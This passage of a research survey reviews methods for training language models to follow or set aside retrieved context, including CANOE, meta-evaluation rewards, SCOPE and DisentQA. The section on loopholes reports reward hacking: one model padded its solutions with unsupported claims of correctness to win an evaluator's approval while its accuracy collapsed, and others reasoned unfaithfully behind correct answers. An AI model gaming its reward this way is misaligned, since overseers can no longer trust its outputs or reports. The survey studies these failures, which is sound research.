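| None | 43.5 | 9.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
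| KAFT | 58.8 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 34.3 |
| KnowPO, SFT stage only | 71.1 | 36.5 | 76.0 | 42.9 |
| KnowPO, both stages | 80.6 | 38.8 | 76.1 | 44.6 |

Adding the DPO stage helped Baichuan2 follow its documents but did almost nothing for Llama2. In both models, the supervised stage's gain over KAFT was larger than the gain DPO then added, so much of the benefit seems to come from the data, which mix useful and useless documents in one prompt. Even after both stages, irrelevant documents more than half the time stopped the models from giving their own answer.

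### Rewards that a program can check

Preference pairs require a person or another model to write a bad answer for every question. Si and colleagues avoided this with CANOE, which uses a form of GRPO. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 questions and passages based on Wikidata facts. Of the passages, 2,000 state the answer plainly, 2,000 require several steps of reasoning, and 1,000 combine up to three passages in random order, so the model has to find the useful one. The other 5,000 are counterfactual versions of these three types.

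The obvious reward is 1 when the model's short answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward improved short answers but made long ones much worse. When the researchers asked for a summary of an article about a comedy club, a model trained this way replied "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o gave long answers an average quality rating of 23.5% after this training, compared with 64.3% before it.

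In CANOE, the model therefore writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer, and it can earn up to three points:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the short answer matches exactly, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required parts. For $R_{\text{proxy}}$, the training program replaces the passage with the model's long answer and asks the question again. The reward is 1 if the model then gives the right short answer.

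Suppose a passage states that Super Mario originated in Canada. The response "Super Mario originated from Canada" gets the proxy point, while "Super Mario is a popular character" probably doesn't. If both responses end with the short answer "Canada" in the right format, the first scores 3 and the second scores 2, so GRPO favours the first.

This training also improved long answers, although every training question had a short one. For Llama-3-8B, the share of responses with no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4% on news summaries, from 77.1% to 84.4% on text simplification and from 58.5% to 64.9% on long-form questions. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, checked whether the statements were supported. The quality rating that GPT-4o gave the long answers also rose, to 79.7%.

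Two of CANOE's gains look larger than they are. Accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2% to 80.9%, but CANOE's training questions use the same 41 relations as ConFiQA, so this is hardly a test on unfamiliar material. The headline average rose from 47.7% to 70.3%, but it relies partly on exact matches, which favor short answers. On the unaltered version of ConFiQA, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share of replies containing the right answer rose only from 59.3% to 84.9%.

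The counterfactual passages helped but were not essential. Training with them raised average accuracy on the short tasks from 51.9% to 73.1%. When Si and colleagues replaced them with factual passages, accuracy still reached 67.8%, about three-quarters of the gain. That average includes ordinary questions, however, so the drop in accuracy on conflicts alone could be larger.

### A model's judgement as the reward

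CANOE still needs a known answer to every training question. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried a reward that can work without known answers. An evaluator model receives a general question about the model's response, such as whether the context supports the answer even if the answer looks false. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "Yes", so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.30.

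One study trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 questions from eight reading-comprehension datasets, with the model acting as its own evaluator. One run used only an exact-match reward. Another also based the reward on the evaluator's answers to three questions: whether the context supports the answer, whether the response uses only the context, and whether the answer matches the correct one.

The second run scored 70.4% on FaithEval, a benchmark that neither run trained on, and the first scored 61.8%. Rentschler and Roberts present this as evidence that models can become more faithful without labels, but the exact-match reward uses labels and the third question includes the correct answer. They report no run with only the two questions about support, so the result shows that such questions can help when added to labels but doesn't show that they can replace them.

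The extra reward also lowered average accuracy on the eight training datasets, from 62.1% with exact match alone to 57.0%. Most of the difference came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. The answers to DROP's counting and arithmetic questions may not appear in the passage, so a reward for using only the passage may have discouraged the necessary calculation.

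### What FaithEval adds

FaithEval's counterfactual part contains 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each comes with a passage that supports a wrong option, and the model earns a point for choosing that option. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly with no passage but followed the false passage only 47.5% of the time. FaithEval's format and subject differ from ConFiQA's, so it is a better test than ConFiQA of whether training on ConFiQA-style facts generalises.

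The table gives the results in per cent. The last three rows come from *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), an audit that compares training methods. Its prompts and scoring differ from those of the other studies, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

| Study | Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | SFT on CANOE's data | 52.0 | 43.0 |
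| | | Context-DPO | 52.0 | 37.5 |
| | | CANOE | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Qwen3-4B-Base | Exact-match reward | 28.2 | 61.8 |
| | | Exact match and evaluator | 28.2 | 70.4 |
| Audit | A 3B model | GRPO | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| | | SFT on conflicts | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| | | DPO | 62.2 | 67.3 |

Context-DPO made Llama-3-8B more faithful on ConFiQA but less faithful on FaithEval, by 14.5 points. SFT on CANOE's data also helped on ConFiQA and hurt on FaithEval. Both methods may have taught the model a form of answer that doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, whether or not they also taught it to follow the passage in general. CANOE used the same data as the SFT run but gained 22.6 points, so the reward or the structured response made a large difference.

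In the audit, by contrast, DPO improved FaithEval scores by 3 to 5 points in three models. SFT on conflicts also helped. The researchers don't claim that either method was better, because the ranking depended on how they extracted the answer from a reply. This sensitivity is also a reason to be cautious about the fall in the rerun of Context-DPO.

GRPO had almost no effect in the two models for which the audit reports it. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't improve faithfulness automatically.

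Qwen3-4B-Base's starting score of 28.2% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This untuned model also had to put its answer in a special format, and it scored only 46.2% on SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer. Part of its improvement was probably learning to respond as the test required. The comparison between the two rewards avoids this problem, but it uses only 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

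### How can a model earn the reward without being faithful?

Each method needs different materials and leaves a different loophole:

| Method | What it needs | What a model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | Altered facts, with a faithful and a stubborn response to each question | To imitate the template, or to avoid true answers |
| KnowPO | A record of the model's own answers, relevance labels and wrong answers from GPT-4 | To prefer a certain length or format |
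| CANOE | Synthetic passages with one short, known answer | To copy text from the passage |
| Meta-evaluation | An evaluator model and, so far, some labels | To persuade the evaluator |

CANOE's proxy reward closes only part of the loophole, because a model could still earn it by copying the whole passage as its long answer or by surrounding the right answer with invented details. Si and colleagues tried adding a length reward to prevent copying, but it made no significant difference to performance. The quality ratings suggest that their models didn't simply copy, and three human raters who compared 90 long responses preferred the trained model's. Neither check guarantees that a longer training run would turn out as well.

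The danger is clearest for meta-evaluation. In an experiment on school mathematics, Rentschler and Roberts rewarded a model only for answering "Yes" when asked of its own solution, "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model filled its solutions with unsupported claims that the answer was right. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the questions largely did. Nobody has yet shown that so few labels would also protect a reward for faithfulness, where the evaluator has to judge whether the context supports the answer instead of checking a single number.

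Even when a model's answer exactly matches the correct one, its reasoning can be unfaithful to the context. *GRACE* (2026) measures how many steps of a model's reasoning agree with its context. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and rewarded only the final answer, its answers improved but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. With a second judge model, the score also fell, from 68.2 to 64.8. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) likewise finds that rewarding only final answers in GRPO worsened unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers in small reasoning models.

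Both studies add a reward for each faithful step. In *GRACE*, this produced better answers and more faithful reasoning than the answer reward alone. The step rewards come from a Qwen3 model, and one of the two judges is also a Qwen model, so the reward model and that judge could make the same mistakes. The other judge, from Google's Gemma family, also showed an improvement, which makes it less likely that the trained models had merely learned to produce text that Qwen models score highly.

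## How is a model taught to set aside irrelevant or false context?

Massachusetts first required children to attend school in 1852. Suppose a prompt asks for that year and includes a passage. A passage about the state's fishing industry is irrelevant. One about the start of compulsory schooling that leaves out the year is on topic but insufficient. One that gives the year as 1872 is false.

In each case, a developer has to choose which answer to train the model to give. One option is the true answer. This works if the model remembers 1852, but otherwise it trains the model to state a date it has no basis for, which may teach it to guess. Another option is the model's own answer from memory, which KAFT used for irrelevant passages. This doesn't teach the model to guess, but it keeps the model's mistakes. A third option is "I don't know", which avoids both problems but trains the model not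 to use what it does remember.

### Mixing useful passages with distractors

Software that searches for documents often returns some that don't help. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) shows that these can mislead a model. Llama-2-13B, an open model, could name the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, but it answered wrongly when the prompt included a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

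Adding the top Google result improved the model's accuracy on three sets of questions and lowered it on the other two. A random passage lowered accuracy on all five, by more than 10 points on average. The model's wrong answers weren't always copied from the passage. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the errors with low-ranked search results, but in only 37% with random passages.

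For training, Yoran and colleagues gave each question one of three passages with equal probability: the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average), or the top result for a different question. The target was always the dataset's correct answer. For multi-step questions, they drew a new passage at each step. A thousand training questions were enough for Natural Questions, and about 400 to 500 were enough for each of two multi-step datasets. By their count, KAFT used over 200,000 examples.

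The table shows how many points the mixture gained, on average, over two simpler kinds of training.

| Passage at test time | Gain over training with no passages | Gain over training with top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Including irrelevant passages in training did not hurt performance when the model was given a good passage, and it helped mainly when the passage was random. With random passages, the model did about as well as one trained and tested without passages, so it had learned to ignore them. The gain with low-ranked results was small, but many of those results are useful, so they don't cleanly test resistance to on-topic distractors.

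After training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% on Natural Questions when given the top search result. Llama-2-70B, without that training, scored 42.4% with its best prompt. Some of the smaller model's lead probably comes from practice with the question format.

Using the correct answer as the training target can teach a model to guess when it doesn't have the answer in memory. To reduce this risk, Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step questions that a version of GPT-3 couldn't answer from memory. They acknowledge that the much smaller Llama model may still not be able to answer all the questions they kept.

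They also tried a method that required no training. The model answers once with the passage and once without it, and a small separate model checks whether the passage implies the answer given with it. If it doesn't, the system uses the answer given without the passage. This stopped passages from doing harm but gave up much of their benefit. The researchers read cases in which the checker had wrongly rejected a helpful passage, and about half were plain mistakes by the checker. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but the passage didn't directly imply it, probably because the model had combined the passage with its memory.

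*RAFT* (2024), a recipe for specialising a model in one collection of documents, uses a related mixture. Some training examples place the document with the answer among distractors, and others include only distractors. The target is the correct answer in both, so the examples without the useful document push the model to memorise facts about the collection. That can make sense for a fixed set of manuals, but for general use it has the drawback Li and colleagues described, because it trains the model to give answers that its prompt doesn't support.

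### When the passage lacks the answer

A passage that lacks the answer but shares the question's topic and vocabulary is harder to recognise as insufficient than a random one. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,344 questions, each with two nearly identical passages, one containing the answer and one missing a key piece of information. For one question about Massachusetts, the insufficient passage is a paragraph about private schools with the words "in Massachusetts in 1852" removed. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

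Most of the 39 models and settings that Zhang and colleagues tested answered when the evidence was insufficient more often than they abstained when it was sufficient. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, answered 56.6% of the questions with insufficient passages and abstained on only 2.1% of those with sufficient ones. With the mode off, the figures were 27.9% and 6.4%. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, reasoning reduced unsupported answers from 32.1% to 17.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning for correct answers contributes to the problem because it often scores an appropriate "I don't know" as a failure.

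They trained four small models with GRPO and the following rewards:

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The results depended heavily on the proportion of sufficient passages in the training data. The next table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions based on SQuAD. The last column counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the sufficient passage and abstains with the insufficient one.

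| Sufficient passages in training | Answers without evidence | Abstains despite evidence | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.4 | 6.0 | 39.5 |
| 0% | 2.2 | 80.1 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 9.6 | 15.0 | 65.1 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 10.5 | 73.4 |
| 75% | 34.5 | 3.0 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

An even split of sufficient and insufficient passages works well because a model earns much more reward by telling them apart than by always answering or always abstaining. If a model is right 80% of the time when it answers from a sufficient passage, telling the passages apart earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with −0.1 for always answering and 0 for always abstaining. If three-quarters of the passages are sufficient, always answering earns 0.35. If all of them are, it earns 0.8, the same as a model that can tell the difference, so there is no longer any extra reward for learning to do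 so.

The sufficient and insufficient passages also have to come from the same source. In one run, Zhang and colleagues took the sufficient passages from multi-step questions and the insufficient ones from SQuAD. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 63.4% of the multi-step questions it should have declined, and declined 61.7% of the SQuAD questions it could have answered. When they switched the sources, it declined 95.6% of the answerable multi-step questions and answered 83.2% of the unanswerable SQuAD ones. The model had apparently learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking for the answer. When every question came with both kinds of passage, all four error rates were below 19%.

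### Is it better to answer from memory or abstain?

Yoran and colleagues reward a model for answering from memory when the passage doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues penalise the same reply, even if it is correct, and call it internal knowledge leakage. The penalty makes sense because their prompt restricts the model to the passage. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about notice periods doesn't want the model to supply the usual period from memory, but someone who asks a general question and gets a poor search result probably wants the model's best answer.

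Where the prompt leaves the choice open, it should depend on how often the model's memory is right. Give a correct answer a value of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-w$. Answering is then worthwhile if the probability of being right exceeds

$$\frac{w}{1+w},$$

which is 50% if an error costs as much as a correct answer gains and 75% if it costs three times as much.

The run with only sufficient passages gives a rough estimate of this probability, since that model answered nearly everything. On the SQuAD questions with insufficient passages, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 12.7% of the time, so abstaining is clearly the better default there. On the multi-step questions it was right 52.8% of the time, although it may have inferred some of those answers from the remaining passages or guessed them.

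A single rule for a whole dataset is still crude, because a model may have learned some of the answers well. KAFT came closer to setting the target question by question, using the model's answer from memory where it gave one and "unsure" where it abstained. A model could also distinguish its sources, replying that the passage doesn't give the year but that its answer from memory is 1852. Zhang and colleagues score such a reply as an ordinary answer, and therefore as an error.

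Their training also raised how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the altered answer from a counterfactual passage, from 29.6% to 47.0%, although the training data contained no such passages. A sufficient passage, like a relevant one, can still be false.

### One question in four contexts

A model needs practice with both false and accurate context to learn to resist the first without ignoring the second. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called MIST and a training method called SCOPE. MIST has 1,000 questions, 800 adapted from existing benchmarks and 200 newly written. Each question appears in four versions that differ only in the added text. One question asks which pack has the lowest price per unit: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36.

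| Version | Added text |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Misleading | A solutions PDF marks the 3-pack |
| Correct | A solutions PDF marks the 24-pack |
| Irrelevant | The handout is a draft and this entry is missing |

The unit prices are $1.75, $2.00 and $1.50, so the 24-pack is the right choice. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the 24-pack in every version except the misleading one, where it chose the 3-pack.

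The main measure is the rate at which the misleading text turns a correct answer into a wrong one:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions right when clean and wrong when misleading}}{\text{questions right when clean}}$$

Qwen3-4B answered 945 questions correctly without the misleading text and got 331 of those wrong after it was added, a flip rate of 35.0%. The rate excludes questions the model got wrong to begin with, so that weak ability isn't mistaken for susceptibility to misleading text. Larger commercial models from earlier in 2026 had lower flip rates, at 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

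SCOPE builds its training data from a separate pool of 5,000 questions. For each one:

1. The researchers run the untrained model on the misleading version and keep its response if it follows the hint to a wrong answer. This becomes the rejected response.
2. The chosen response is the model's own correct solution to the clean version. If it has none, they obtain one from the same model with a private hint, which they leave out of the training prompt.
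3. They attach this pair of responses to all four versions of the prompt.

The method then applies the ordinary DPO loss with equal weight on each version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac14\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{misleading}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{irrelevant}}\big)$$

This produced 1,393 sets of four for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B. The table compares SCOPE with three alternatives. The last four columns give accuracy in per cent for each version.

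| Model | Method | Flip rate | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 35.0 | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| | Warning in the prompt | 18.3 | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| | SFT, four versions | 17.4 | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 |
| | DPO, misleading only | 19.1 | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| | SCOPE | 16.3 | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 31.5 | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
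| | Warning in the prompt | 21.6 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| | SFT, four versions | 20.4 | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 |
| | DPO, misleading only | 23.3 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| | SCOPE | 20.6 | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

SCOPE cut the flip rate by about half in Qwen3-4B and a third in Llama-3.2-3B, with no loss of accuracy on the other three versions. But a sentence warning the model that added text may be unreliable achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction in both models, with no training. The differences in flip rate between SCOPE and SFT are within the margin of error. SCOPE's main advantage is that it was the only method that didn't reduce accuracy with correct hints in either model. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

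The SFT runs used the same four versions and chosen responses, yet accuracy with correct hints fell by 5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Balanced data therefore don't fully explain SCOPE's result, and the rejected responses seem to matter too.

SCOPE also provides some newer evidence on distractors. On GSM-IC, a set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant details added, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 90.7% after training. Training on misleading hints alone raised it to 90.0%, so adding examples with irrelevant context made little difference on this test.

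### Why training on misleading hints alone backfires

In the misleading version of the pack question, the note names the 3-pack and the rejected response chooses it. A model can lower the training loss by working out the unit prices or by learning to avoid whatever the note names. If every training example has a misleading note, both methods work equally well. But when the note correctly names the 24-pack, a model that has learned to avoid the note's answer will avoid the 24-pack.

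That appears to have happened in Llama-3.2-3B. After training on misleading hints alone, it answered 70.9% of the clean questions correctly but only 56.4% when the prompt included a correct hint. A model that ignored hints would score about the same on both, so this one must have been rejecting correct answers. Adding training examples with correct hints removes the benefit of rejecting hints, because the chosen response in those examples agrees with the hint.

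Accuracy with correct hints fell much less in Qwen3-4B, from 98.1% to 95.4%. Leaving the correct-hint examples out of SCOPE lowered it only to 96.6%, and the flip rate improved slightly, to 15.7%. Llama-3.2-3B may have been more vulnerable because it is worse at solving the questions itself, and a model that can't work out the answer learns to distrust hints more easily than it learns to solve the problem. The researchers had to use the private hint to get a correct response for 38% of Llama-3.2-3B's training questions, compared with 6% for Qwen3-4B.

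Using the same pair of responses for all four prompts also matters. When Sun and colleagues used unmatched pairs instead, Qwen3-4B's flip rate was 23.6%.

One weakness of the design is that the right answer is the same in every version, so a model could satisfy the training objective by ignoring all hints. The trained models still benefited from correct hints, which raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 8.0 points over the clean version after training, compared with 9.0 before.

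### Weighing memory against the document

Many MIST questions, such as the one about pack prices, contain everything needed to check a hint. A question about a mayor or a founding date usually doesn't, so the model can only check the document against its memory. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "situated faithfulness" to mean the ability to answer correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They test models from 2024 on each question twice, once with a true document and once with a false one, and average the two accuracies. Some of the false documents are real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the Reddit questions correctly from memory, but only 12.5% when the prompt included the mistaken post.

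A simple rule keeps the model's own answer when the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise uses the document's answer. This raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 51.0% to 58.7% without training. A rule based on the model's confidence in the document scored only 50.0%, so the model's confidence was a better guide to its own knowledge than to a text. GPT-4o did better when it reasoned about the conflict itself, scoring up to 24.2 points higher than with ordinary prompting.

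Llama-3-8B was poor at this kind of reasoning, so Huang and colleagues trained it with DPO on arguments it wrote itself. When its remembered answer was wrong, they showed it a true document, asked it to explain why the document was right, and used that explanation as the chosen response. They then told it, falsely, that the document was wrong, and used its defence of its own answer as the rejected response. When its remembered answer was right, they showed it a false document and used the defence of its answer as the chosen response instead.

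The average score rose to 62.4%. The next table shows how much accuracy was lost when the document was true. "Before" is ordinary prompting, and "after" is the trained model, which reasons about both answers before it chooses. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of documents that would have to be false for the trained model to be more accurate overall.

| Questions | Right from memory | True document, before | After | False document, before | After | Break-even share |
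|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 9.7 | 71.6 | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 | 85.3 | 12.0 | 61.0 | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 98.3 | 89.3 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 87.3 | 76.3 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 31% |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 91.3 | 70.0 | 2.7 | 29.3 | 44% |
| ClashEval | 19.3 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 40% |

An average that gives true and false documents equal weight suits a collection in which half the documents are false, but most collections contain far fewer. For questions about common knowledge that many posts get wrong, as in RedditQA, the trained model is the better choice at almost any proportion of false documents. For FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, the trained model would lower overall accuracy unless nearly half the documents were false. This loss was already present before the training. When Llama-3-8B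 reasoned about both answers without this training, its accuracy with true FreshQA documents fell to 66.0%, and training raised it to 70.0%.

### False document or true correction?

After training, Llama-3-8B rejected a document naming Richard Daley as mayor of Philadelphia because it contradicted the model's stored knowledge of his years in Chicago. This was correct, but the same reasoning would lead the model to reject true news of a recent election.

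Besides its confidence in a memory, a model needs an estimate of how likely the fact is to have changed and how reliable the source is. Let $r$ be the probability that the remembered answer is still right, and $e$ the share of false documents from this kind of source. If a document contradicts the model's memory, and one of the two is right, the probability that it is the document is

$$\frac{(1-r)(1-e)}{(1-r)(1-e)+r\,e}.$$

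The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose the model was 98% sure of two facts during training, the capital of a country and the head of a company, and that 5% of documents are false. The capital almost certainly hasn't changed, so $r$ is about 0.98 and a document that contradicts the model's memory has a 28% chance of being right. If there is a one-in-four chance that the company has changed its head since training, $r$ falls to about 0.74 and a contradicting document has an 87% chance of being right. If that document came from a source that is wrong half the time, its chance would be only 27%. A model that was equally sure of two facts during training can therefore be justified in trusting its memory of one and a contradicting document about the other.

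SCOPE doesn't teach a model to distinguish true updates from false ones, because Sun and colleagues excluded questions whose answers change over time. Huang and colleagues' FreshQA test comes closer, since it includes both true documents and altered copies of them. But an altered copy looks much like the original, and their training method gives the model no information about a document's date or origin. A more suitable training set would pair true updates with false ones written in the same style, and would vary the date, the source and the kind of fact.

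Such a model would also need a reason to believe the date and source. In MIST, hints presented as authoritative misled Qwen3-4B most. Its flip rate was 60.9% when the hint was attributed to an answer key and 52.0% for a retrieved document, but 15.8% for a forum reply and 14.3% for a user's opinion. SCOPE halved the first two rates without removing the difference. These labels are only words in the prompt, so anyone who forges a document can write them. The software that retrieves a page can separately record its address and retrieval time, which a forger can't change by editing the text.

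## Can a model be trained to use context or memory on request?

A model often can't distinguish a forged document from a true correction, but the person who supplies the document may know which it is. A historian who pastes in a wartime propaganda leaflet might first ask what its writers claimed and then ask what happened. A model trained with KAFT can't serve both requests, because the training fixes one order of priority for every prompt: relevant context, then memory, then irrelevant context. The indicator token of Wang and colleagues lets the user strengthen the influence of the prompt, but not ask for memory.

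A model could instead give both answers and label their sources, or give one answer from whichever source the user names in the prompt.

### Both answers at once

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to write two labelled answers to every question, one from the passage and one from memory. An application could then show where the two answers differ. The training questions, such as "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?", come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each appears with up to four kinds of context.

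| Context | Passage | Target from context | Target from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A list of Ukraine's neighbours | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Counterfactual | The same list, with Brazil in place of Ukraine | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | A passage about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

DisentQA creates its counterfactual passages with the swapping method of Longpre and colleagues, which works only when the answer is a named entity. The training data contained 30,653 counterfactual examples and 85,540 examples of each of the other kinds. The target for the answer from memory is always the dataset's true answer, whereas KAFT used the model's own answer. DisentQA therefore also trains the model to produce facts it may never have learned.

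The next table shows results, in per cent, for the 11-billion-parameter T5 on 1,365 test questions. The model in the first row was trained in the ordinary way to give a single answer, and the models in the other rows give two.

| Training contexts | Right from factual passage | Right from counterfactual passage | Rejects random passage | Same answer twice, counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
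| Factual only, one answer | 79.3 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Factual and counterfactual | 80.4 | 76.9 | – | 92.5 |
| Factual, empty and random | 80.2 | 64.6 | 35.6 | 99.7 |
| All four | 78.1 | 84.9 | 99.5 | 18.5 |

Only the model trained on all four kinds of context usually gave two different answers when the passage was counterfactual. Counterfactual examples also made it much better at rejecting random passages. Without them, the two targets differ only when one of them is "unanswerable", so a model can put its remembered answer in both places and still do well on factual examples. The model in the third row seems to have done this. When it failed to reject a random passage, it always gave the same answer twice. For example, when asked who won the women's Royal Rumble match in 2018, it answered "Naomi" in both places, although Asuka won.

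Writing a second answer didn't make the model more faithful to its passage. A model trained on the same four contexts to give only the answer from context scored 85.0% on counterfactual passages, almost the same as the model that gave two answers. The reason to ask for two answers is the extra information, which is useful only if the second answer really comes from memory.

### How much of the "remembered" answer is memory?

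If the second answer depended only on the model's weights, its accuracy would be the same whatever the passage contained. In fact it varied widely:

| Context | Accuracy of the answer from memory |
|---|---|
| Empty | 31.1% |
| Random | 30.2% |
| Counterfactual | 44.7% |
| Factual | 74.9% |

When the passage is factual, the model can copy the answer from it, and training encourages this because both targets are the same. The counterfactual result is more surprising, because software had removed the true answer from the passage. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model uses hints in the remaining text. For example, a country that borders Poland, Slovakia, Hungary and Moldova is recognisably Ukraine, even when it is named Brazil.

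In one example, the question asks for "the guy" on the television show *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, and the original passage names Jonathan Cheban. Given the original passage, the model's answer from memory was Scott Disick. When the passage named Jason Momoa instead, the model's answer from memory changed to Kanye West, although its weights were the same.

Sometimes the model gave the passage's answer when it should have answered from memory. When a passage credited Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud with founding psychoanalysis, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both answers. The model also made the reverse error, answering "Johnny Depp" twice when a passage named Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*.

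Many of the remembered answers also came from the fine-tuning data. Some test questions have the same answers as training questions, and when these were excluded, DisentQA's accuracy without a passage fell from 31.1% to 7.4%. A model trained only to answer without passages fell from 27.7% to 9.8%, so DisentQA's small lead disappeared. Questions with rarer answers are probably harder anyway, which would explain some of the fall. But when DisentQA was given counterfactual passages, only 18% of its answers from memory hadn't appeared as answers during fine-tuning.

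T5 dates from 2019, and its limited knowledge could partly explain these results. More recent work with small models finds a similar imbalance. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) applied this kind of training to BanglaT5, a model for the Bangla language. The model's answers from context scored 0.86 for similarity to the expected answer when the passages were factual and 0.87 when they were counterfactual. Its answers from memory scored only 0.23 when the passages were counterfactual.

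### Two prompts that differ only in intent

Minder and colleagues ask the model for one answer and tell it in the prompt which source to use. Each prompt contains a passage, an intent and a question. In one example, the passage describes Pasi Rautiainen as a Finnish-born artist who received honorary citizenship of Tunisia, and the question asks where he is a citizen. The target answer is Tunisia if the intent is "Only consider the context in answering the query" and Finland if it is "Ignore the context in answering the query". The training data contain both versions, whose prompts differ only in the intent, so the model has to use the intent to reduce its error on both.

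Pair accuracy measures whether it has learned to do this. For a set $S$ of question-context pairs,

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,c)\in S} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat a(q,c,\text{context}) = a(q,c)\big]\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat a(q,c,\text{memory}) = a(q)\big].$$

Here $\hat a$ is the model's reply, $a(q,c)$ is the answer given by the context, and $a(q)$ is the answer without context. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the indicators, so a pair counts only if both replies are right.

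A model that always copies from the passage answers "London" under both intents, which is right only under the first. Every product is 1 × 0, so the model's pair accuracy is zero even though half of its replies are right. The table compares this model with three other invented ones.

| Behaviour | Right when asked for context | Right when asked for memory | Average accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
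| Always copies | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always uses memory | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks a source at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the intent, with independent errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The measure can't distinguish a model that ignores the intent from one that follows it but can't recall the fact, so it is most informative for facts the model reliably recalls.

### Training on 2,048 examples

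Minder and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 2,048 examples. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, and added adapters only to the attention layers. The examples came from BaseFakepedia, a set of counterfactual passages written by a language model about 23 kinds of fact, such as capital cities and the makers of products. For comparison, they left the weights unchanged and put ten solved examples in the prompt.

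On new questions of the same kind, pair accuracy was about 90% after fine-tuning and 88% with the ten examples. The fine-tuned model scored 95% in a later comparison in the paper. Scores for this model and the fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B ranged from 85% to 95%.

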